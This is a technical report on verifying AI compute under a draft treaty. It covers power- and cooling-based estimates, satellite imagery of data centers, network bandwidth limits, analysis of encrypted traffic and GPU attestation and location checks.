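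| The hidden work resembles one of two 8-bit language-model workloads that cost at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm, with its data loaded, for the whole period | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again gives the largest reduction in absolute terms, shrinking the gap between the work's highest and lowest possible energy use from 1.09 picojoules to 0.05. The 0.05 figure is an assumption. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with the original ones to within 2–3%, but the verifier's hardware might be from a different generation or be cooled differently. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β* would be about 0.54.

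Repeating the work hardly helps unless the verifier knows the clock speed. The clock speed usually determines the voltage, and β* stays at about 1 when the clock speed is unknown. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the site could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can use any of these methods today. The figure of 0.34 and those below it therefore describe a possible future system.

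The assumption about language models is based on one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, processing real text. Processing useful data takes more energy than processing zeros, so the same spare energy is enough for about a fifth as many operations. The assumption fails if the operator finds useful work that takes less energy than those two workloads. Kimpson and colleagues call the result a case study and do not claim a universal minimum.

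They also consider hidden work in 16-bit numbers, because they argue that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. This gives a β* of 0.66 with no other help, or 0.23 if the verifier repeats the declared work under the conditions above. The argument is reasonable for the A100 but may not hold for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use that format. A verifier who assumed 16-bit training on newer chips would underestimate how much work could be hidden.

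Even the lowest bound may be too loose for a strict treaty. At peak speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the single-chip bound applied to each of them, a β* of 1.16 would allow 9.4 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, 0.34 would allow 2.8 × 10²⁴, and 0.059 would allow 4.8 × 10²³. Even at the lowest of these, which requires every assumption to hold, the operator could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about two months. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues do not have a bound for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread the declared work across chips.

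A verifier could leave less room for hidden work by requiring declared work to fill the machine. In the formula, a declared load of 95% limits hidden 8-bit work to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, whatever the energy reading. Real workloads fall well short of that load, because h measures them against the published peak. Kimpson and colleagues reached only 79% of that peak with 16-bit multiplications, and a chip that is in use all day may still have a low h if it spends much of its time waiting for memory or other chips. The verifier would therefore need to know how fast the declared work could have run on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modeling, along with predicting the power a workload should draw, among the open problems for power meters and other analog sensors.

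All the measurements came from one type of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would include losses in power supplies and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty about overhead and raise β. They also used only the total energy over each period. Their model lets the energy per operation vary freely over time, so the shape of the power curve gives no further information about how much computation took place. Real chips cannot change their voltage and power without limit, and a model that included these limits might give a tighter bound.

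### Cooling load

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so a verifier can also measure that energy at the cooling system. In a water-cooled building, the heat removed per second equals the mass of water flowing per second times its temperature rise times the specific heat of water, 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per °C. A load of 100 megawatts that warms the water by 10°C needs a flow of about 2,400 kilograms per second. An error of 0.5°C in measuring that rise changes the estimate by 5%, or 5 megawatts.

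Heat measurements are useful mainly as a check on the electricity meter. Chips give off heat whether their power comes from the grid or from a generator on site, so a building that releases much more heat than its metered supply can explain has another source of power. But a heat measurement estimates the same energy as an electricity measurement, so it leaves the same uncertainty about how many operations the chips performed.

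It is also slow. Chips, metal and water all have to warm up before the heat reaches the sensor. A simple model describes this delay with a time constant τ, the time the temperature takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. The share of a regular swing that remains is

1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

where f is the frequency of the swing. Take an illustrative τ of 60 seconds. For a swing at 1 hertz, 2πfτ is 377, so a 10-megawatt swing in power becomes a swing of about 27 kilowatts in heat. For a load that rises and falls once an hour, 2πfτ is about 0.1 and more than 99% of the swing remains. Heat readings can therefore show that a large job started or stopped a few minutes ago, but the cadence of its training steps would disappear into the noise of pumps, fans and weather.

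### Cooling equipment in satellite images

A verifier with no access to the site can look at the cooling equipment from above and estimate how much heat it could remove. Epoch AI uses this method for its public database. Its researchers recognize a data center by the combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

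Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put up roofs. To count the fans on each cooling unit, the researchers need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. From the type of unit and the number and size of its fans, they estimate its cooling capacity, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate

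IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The power of the whole facility is estimated by multiplying IT power by an overhead factor, which is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless better information is available. This factor accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

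At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by industry-standard conversions, within 1% of the model's estimate.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. According to Epoch AI, the true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate and still fit the specifications, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It had adjusted the model using those same figures, so the model may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI's broader analysis puts 80% of its estimates of IT power within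 a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts for an estimate of 100 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. When the researchers applied their model for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. They noticed the mistake because of this result and found that the units were air-cooled condensers, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. A verifier can reduce this risk by comparing several kinds of evidence. For each building of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six figures from company reports and its own models of chips and cooling. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

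Other groups may find these estimates hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. A similar model by the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

Finding all the sites is harder than measuring one. Epoch AI covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. It compared its database with estimates of chip sales and concluded in December 2026 that it covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. An intelligence agency could probably do better, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States. But some designs are hard for anyone to identify. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious cooling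 fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### From megawatts to computing capacity

The number of operations a megawatt can support depends on the chips, which satellite images do not show. Epoch AI usually infers their type from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips the owner had at the time. It expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

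How much computing capacity a megawatt supports depends heavily on the chips. In *Google Omaha*, its database entry for that site, Epoch AI estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A verifier estimating capacity from power could therefore make a bigger error by assuming the wrong generation of chips than by miscounting the cooling fans used to estimate the power.

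These estimates are accurate enough to show what a site could do. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 199,000 of them could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁰ a second. At 40% of that speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a week. If the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, this would take between five and ten days. The site is large enough for such a run, but the images would look the same if it spent the week answering search queries. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this as speculative.

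### Evidence of activity

Cooling equipment may be installed but not running, so Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to find out when a site starts operating. Warm air above the cooling units is good evidence that the machines inside are running, but a verifier could not easily convert its temperature into megawatts, because it also depends on the wind, the outdoor air and the fan speed.

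A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, which lists their number and size. Operators often install enough backup generation to cover the site's peak load, so the generators' total capacity can provide an estimate of that load. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permits also mostly show plans, and can be out of date because operators may change those plans or delay construction.

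Water records help in estimating a site's load only if the site evaporates water for cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 100-megawatt site, it would use about 3,600 cubic meters of water a day. A fall in that figure could mean that the chips were less busy or that the weather had turned cooler. The chillers at Abilene release their heat into the air, so a water bill there would reveal little about the load. Water records could still help a verifier identify the cooling system. Evaporative cooling for the 1.5 gigawatts mistakenly attributed to Fairwater would have needed more than 50,000 cubic meters a day, so a water permit for a small fraction of that would have exposed the mistake.

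Electricity records are the best of these sources for measuring activity over weeks or months. A site with a 100-megawatt connection that uses 60 gigawatt-hours in 30 days has drawn an average of 83 megawatts, so it was clearly in heavy use. To find how much of that energy reached the computers, the verifier has to divide the total by the facility's overhead factor. The result is 50 gigawatt-hours if the factor is 1.2 and 43 if it is 1.4. The records may also leave out power from on-site generators, such as the natural gas turbines that Epoch AI identified in its images of Abilene.

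Even with a perfect record of energy use, a verifier must still convert joules into operations. The verifier can conclude that a small site stayed within the legal limit if its total energy for a year, divided by the lowest plausible energy per operation, gives fewer operations than the limit allows. For a large site, the verifier also needs the operator's declaration and some way to check it.

### Outside estimates of a model's training

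Estimating the computation behind a particular model is harder still, because the outsider has to know which chips worked on it and for how long. A company's total computing budget does not reveal this, since the same budget could pay for one enormous training run, dozens of smaller ones, or mostly inference. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 per hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending.

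In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Such progress takes place inside the company, which may explain the overestimates. Outsiders who assume that a better model needed a proportionally larger training run will count improved methods as additional computation.

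In an earlier correction, Anthropic contacted the writer Ethan Mollick after he published an article. According to Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

One outsider's revision shows how such estimates go wrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of Kaplan's statement on LessWrong, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, revised an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models. A common formula for the operations in pretraining is

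operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. The estimate grows with the square of the number of parameters, because the number of training tokens also grows with it. Nesov had inferred the number of parameters partly from the price of using the model and an assumed profit margin, so an error in the margin would have strongly affected the estimate.

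Nesov also changed the assumed number format from 8-bit to 16-bit. The estimated number of operations fell to a quarter, but the estimated amount of hardware only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Uncertainty about number formats, which weakens power measurements, therefore also affects estimates made without any measurement. Nesov chose the new values to agree with Kaplan's statement, so they do not independently confirm it.

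Epoch AI's typical error for the power of a building, a factor of 1.4, is small compared with a factor of four. The estimates for Claude were also mostly too high, so averaging many outsiders' estimates would not have removed the error. It is unclear whether estimates for other companies are too high as well. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company cannot see its competitors' training data but believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders rarely learn how wrong their estimates were.

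backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because smaller and less visible sites might be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. At 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months for such a run. A site of that size is about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

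## What network traffic shows about the work and its users

Chips in a data center exchange data with one another over fast links, and a much smaller amount of data crosses the site boundary to users, other data centers and the rest of the internet. Internal traffic can help distinguish training from inference, because training makes chips exchange far more data. The data crossing the boundary can help identify whom the work serves.

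### Why training needs more communication than serving users

In training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model must exchange gradients with the other groups at every step. There is one gradient per parameter, so with a trillion parameters and two-byte gradients, each synchronization involves 2 terabytes of traffic in each direction.

Each group of chips that serves users also holds a copy of the model, but these copies never change, so the groups have nothing to synchronize. They receive prompts and send answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 4 megabytes a second. Training with ten-second steps requires sending 200 gigabytes of gradients a second, or 50,000 times as much.

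This contrast exists only in traffic between groups of chips. Within a group, the chips share the work on a single copy of the model and constantly exchange intermediate results, in both inference and training. A verifier therefore has to know which chips belong to which group.

One way to use the difference is to tap the internal cables and compare the traffic with the operator's declaration. Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an unsolved problem. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

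### Limiting the links between groups of chips

The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart propose would make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not have to recognize them. Each pod of 128 chips would have an outside connection of about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors would check the networking equipment on visits and watch it with cameras.

Scher and Thiergart derived the limit from published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

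| Use of a pod of 128 chips | Data crossing the pod's boundary | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with 100 times less data per exchange and 100 times fewer exchanges | 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Reading users' prompts | 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each | 85 kilobytes per second |
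| Proposed limit | | 125 kilobytes per second |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The second row roughly allows for methods that reduce communication, but the limit would still make training with them about 100 times slower. Scher and Thiergart also considered splitting a model by layers, so that pods pass on intermediate results instead of gradients. They calculated that, even with those results compressed 100-fold, 128 pods would process about 1,250 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

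A limit this strict would also inconvenience honest operators. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart leave open how inspectors would supervise those transfers. Most pods might have to handle only text, not images or video, because a one-megabyte image would occupy a pod's whole connection for eight seconds. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, for instance by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

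The limit does not restrict what a pod does internally. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. One pod could complete 10²³ operations, the draft treaty's ceiling for post-training, in about 23 days, but would need more than seven months to reach the treaty's general limit of 10²⁴. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to preventing very large pretraining runs than fine-tuning.

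### Training over slow links

Scher and Thiergart based their allowance for low-communication training on small experiments. Developers have since used such methods on much larger models, mostly to combine chips in different places.

In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google DeepMind team, describes a version that divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes one at each step. The team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model to find how much bandwidth would keep the chips computing 99% of the time. The new method needed 2.2 gigabits per second, or 0.53 when the team compressed each value to four bits, compared with 195 for ordinary training.

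*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. It reports that the links carried 2–5 gigabits per second and that training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In separate tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched ordinary training on benchmarks. Because the groups do not wait for one another, their power swings need not coincide, which could also make such a run harder to detect with a facility power meter.

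*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public example, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. By the formula 6 × N × D, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the draft treaty's limit. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at 14 bits each, so each upload was about 2 gigabytes, compared with 144 gigabytes for a full set of two-byte gradients. Because they uploaded once every 30 steps instead of at every step, each participant sent about 2,200 times less data than in ordinary training.

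The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this comparison does not show that the method would work for a frontier model.

A reduction of 2,200 times is still less than the 10,000 times that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Suppose a pod of 128 H100s did one participant's share of the work on Covenant-72B. It would compute 30 steps in under two minutes, then take more than four hours to upload the result at 1 megabit per second. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office cable, the upload would take 16 seconds. The proposal therefore works against this method, but only with a limit far below the speed of standard equipment. An operator could exchange updates less often,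 but the model would be somewhat worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a model with 1.1 billion parameters was slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges and worse again with 500.

Developers can also compress other kinds of communication. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) studies training in which several chips share the work on one long text. On eight A100s, this training was more than 20 times slower over a connection of 300 megabits per second than over one of 100 gigabits per second. With compression, training over the slow connection progressed almost as fast as over the fast one. The model had only 800 million parameters.

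A verifier cannot conclude from slow links between two sites that they are doing separate work. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a computer helping to train an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet never used more than 500 megabits per second. Such low-communication training matters most for rules that treat each site separately. The lapsed US executive order counted clusters whose internal links ran at more than 100 gigabits per second, so it would have treated DeepMind's four regions as separate clusters even while they trained one model.

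### Reinforcement learning and large inference clusters

Reinforcement learning needs less communication because many of its chips only run inference to generate practice attempts, while a smaller group, the trainers, updates the weights. The inference chips then need the new weights, and the trainers must synchronize with each other.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that most of each weight update has no effect on the inference chips, which store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so gradually that, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same after each step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, sending only the changed weights cut an update from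 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the inference chips still received exactly the right weights. With an update every 50 seconds, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 90% of the time fell from about 20 gigabits per second to 0.2. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, reported a similar reduction, about 100-fold, and proposed sending updates this way between data centers.

Under the 1-megabit limit, a pod could receive such an update in 19 minutes instead of 31 hours. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update of 1% of the weights would still take about 44 hours, so the limit would slow reinforcement learning on the largest models much more than on small ones.

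Communication between trainers is harder to reduce. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced it to 2.6 gigabits per second for the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the trainers may be only a small part of the system, and a pod that generates practice attempts sends out text, as a pod serving customers does. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a similar problem with synthetic data. If most of the computation behind a new model went into generating its training data, a bandwidth limit would hardly slow that work.

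Inference clusters pose the opposite problem, because they may need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The Llama model does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, and large models run more efficiently when more chips share the work, so Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 chips. If efficient inference came to need pods of 1,000 H100s, a single pod could complete 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and limits on bandwidth between pods would no longer enforce the draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors will have to revise the pod size and the bandwidth limit as methods change.

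### What encrypted traffic reveals at the site boundary

Operators normally encrypt data that crosses the site boundary, so someone who taps the cable cannot read prompts and answers or tell a file of model weights from a backup of old emails. They can still see how much data passes, when it passes, and the network addresses at each end.

Traffic volume is most useful when combined with a power reading. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that 100,000 GPUs could generate 200 million tokens a second. Chatbot services often send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, which would bring outgoing traffic to 40 gigabytes a second. If a site of that size drew full power but sent out only 1% of that traffic, its chips would probably not be streaming answers to outside users. They might be training a model, running a simulation,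 or doing inference for agents whose output stays in the building.

Heavy traffic is weaker evidence, because it does not rule out training. The links in DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run carried at most 5 gigabits a second, so a distributed training run like that could account for less than 2% of the traffic at a busy site carrying 320 gigabits (40 gigabytes) a second. The direction of the traffic may help, since groups of machines that synchronize a model send about as much as they receive, while a chatbot service usually sends more than it receives.

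Addresses can show whether data goes to another data center, a company's office or thousands of home internet connections. Regular two-way transfers between two AI data centers would be a good reason to ask whether they were training a model together. But an address identifies a network connection, not a person. A customer who connects through a cloud service or a relay appears under the address of that service or relay, so identifying the customer requires other records.

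### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Packet sizes and timing can also reveal something about content. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the data but hardly changes its length. When a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, the size of each encrypted packet depends on the length of the token inside.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could learn about a conversation with a language model from the sizes and arrival times of its encrypted packets. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also asked each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet data to pick out the conversations about money laundering.

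McDonald and Bar Or rated each classifier by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71%. They then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same 17 models, a threshold that caught 20% of the target conversations produced no false alarms. At a threshold that caught half of the target conversations, there were still no false alarms for eight of these models, but for the other nine at most 10.5% of flags were correct.

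The projection goes further than the data support, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 3,900 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if it caught 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. An eavesdropper could do better, though, by collecting more training data, which improved the classifiers in a further test, or by watching the same user over several conversations.

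Operators can make the method less effective. On one of the most vulnerable models, sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% while doubling or tripling the traffic. Random padding lowered another model's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added such padding, which the two researchers think probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. Sending more tokens at a time seems to help more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and in the projection fewer than 1% of the method's flags for that model were correct.

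A verifier at a data center would face further obstacles. The verifier would need recordings of the same model answering questions on each topic of interest. They would also have to separate one conversation from another, which is impossible if the operator sends them all through a single encrypted tunnel. The method relies on streaming, so it would reveal much less about a service that returns a finished document in one piece. Even a correctly identified topic would not show the user's purpose, because a question about money laundering could come from a bank's lawyer or a criminal.

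### Records of everything that enters and leaves

A verifier that could read all the traffic would learn much more about end use, but it would also see customers' private data and the operator's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues designed a system that commits the operator to a record of the traffic without showing it to the verifier.

A gateway device on every cable between the data center and the outside world would compute a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can use it to recover the data. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick any hash and challenge the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would confirm that the data matches the hash and rerun the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. They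 would also check whether the work was permitted, and would send the verifier only the result of these checks.

The verifier would not have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

The design also does not require a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Other splitters let both sides check that the device handles the traffic correctly. The device releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of their headers that could carry hidden messages. It fills those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so neither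 can choose them.

Very short records would be easy to guess from their hashes. If each record held a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover passages of up to about seven tokens in a month, so they suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. In the worst case, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data for each year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

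So far, Cankaya and colleagues have designed and simulated the system but built no hardware. The Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data center often carries 100 gigabits per second. They also left several essential parts to others, including the secure facility, the methods for rerunning work and testing whether it was permitted, and the inspections to confirm that no other cable or radio link leaves the site. Some components are well established. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

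The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Rounding can make the answers differ slightly when the model runs again, so the check has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use those differences to hide data, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

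A perfect gateway would make it hard to get results out of the site unrecorded, but it would not prevent hidden work inside. The gateway would be a serious obstacle when the result is a new model of a terabyte or more. But the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, and Cankaya and colleagues think that stopping leaks that small is probably futile. To detect hidden work, the verifier would have to account for how the chips spend their time.

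## Chip attestation and on-site inspection

Power meters and network taps measure computation from outside the chips. A verifier can also collect signed evidence that the chips produce about themselves, or send inspectors into the building. Signed evidence covers only the chips that provide it, so somebody has to check that no others are running. Inspectors can count chips but cannot see what software runs on them. Proposals for strict agreements therefore often combine signed evidence with inspection.

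### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on a secret key that, according to Ansari, Nvidia fuses into each H100 during manufacture. The chip signs messages with this key, and Nvidia's certificates let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip without learning the key. Each time the GPU starts, secure boot blocks any firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature.

To check a GPU, the verifier sends it a new random number, called a nonce. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, typically by hashing them, and returns a signed report that contains the measurements and the nonce. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a report from before a firmware change. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares each measurement with its expected value.

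Nvidia generates the expected values whenever it builds a new version of its driver or firmware. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service that distributes them, they cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state during startup and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads into the GPU. Nvidia's servers can also do the comparison. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, does this daily or on demand and shows the operator whether each GPU passed. The service attests the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not Hopper chips such as the H100, for which Nvidia has other tools.

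A failed check does not prove tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, a repair permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warns that older drivers then report a mismatch even though the chip works normally.

### What the signature covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in an attestation result. They identify the GPU and its model, give the driver and firmware versions, and show whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field identifies the program, the AI model or the tenant, or gives the clock speed or the number of operations. A GPU training an AI model could produce the same result as one answering customers' questions.

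A GPU's attestation does not identify the program that ran, because it covers only the layers beneath the program. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that AI applications run unchanged in the chip's protected mode, while the drivers under them need substantial changes. To learn which program ran, a verifier would also need a measurement from the CPU that started it. Ansari notes that Intel's TDX could in principle isolate a whole virtual machine used for training.

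The hash of one program may reveal little about a computation's purpose, because the same Python interpreter can run a weather model or a training script. Attestation would also have to cover the scripts, weights and data. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially when an operator deliberately obscures its code.

Even a complete set of measurements would show only which software had loaded, not what its output was for.

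The verifier also has to trust Nvidia, which controls the certificates and the expected values. Nvidia's reference files label many measurements only by number, and one user asked on its developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A Chinese operator might not accept an American company in this role, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese chipmaker.

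An operator that owns the chips can also take them to a laboratory and try to extract their keys. Ansari thinks commercial attestation is still far from being able to resist a state with physical access, but that the gap is narrowing. Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for protecting programs on CPUs, has been successfully attacked repeatedly.

It is less clear how well attestation works at scale. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several chips. However, NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* now includes multi-GPU examples for Hopper and Blackwell. Some NVIDIA network cards and switches can also attest, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Verifying a training run on thousands of chips would still require evidence that ties all of them to the same job.

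### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out a data center in mainland China. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. To fake a nearby location, the operator would need to extract the chip's key and use it on a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart therefore call protection of the key the main security issue.

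The main use for location checks today is to catch smugglers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in an interview that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the team simulated. CSET nevertheless warns that timed replies have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

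In December 2025, Nvidia said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches, and that its monitoring software would be optional. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from signal delays, starting with Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that by November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in the region to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners.

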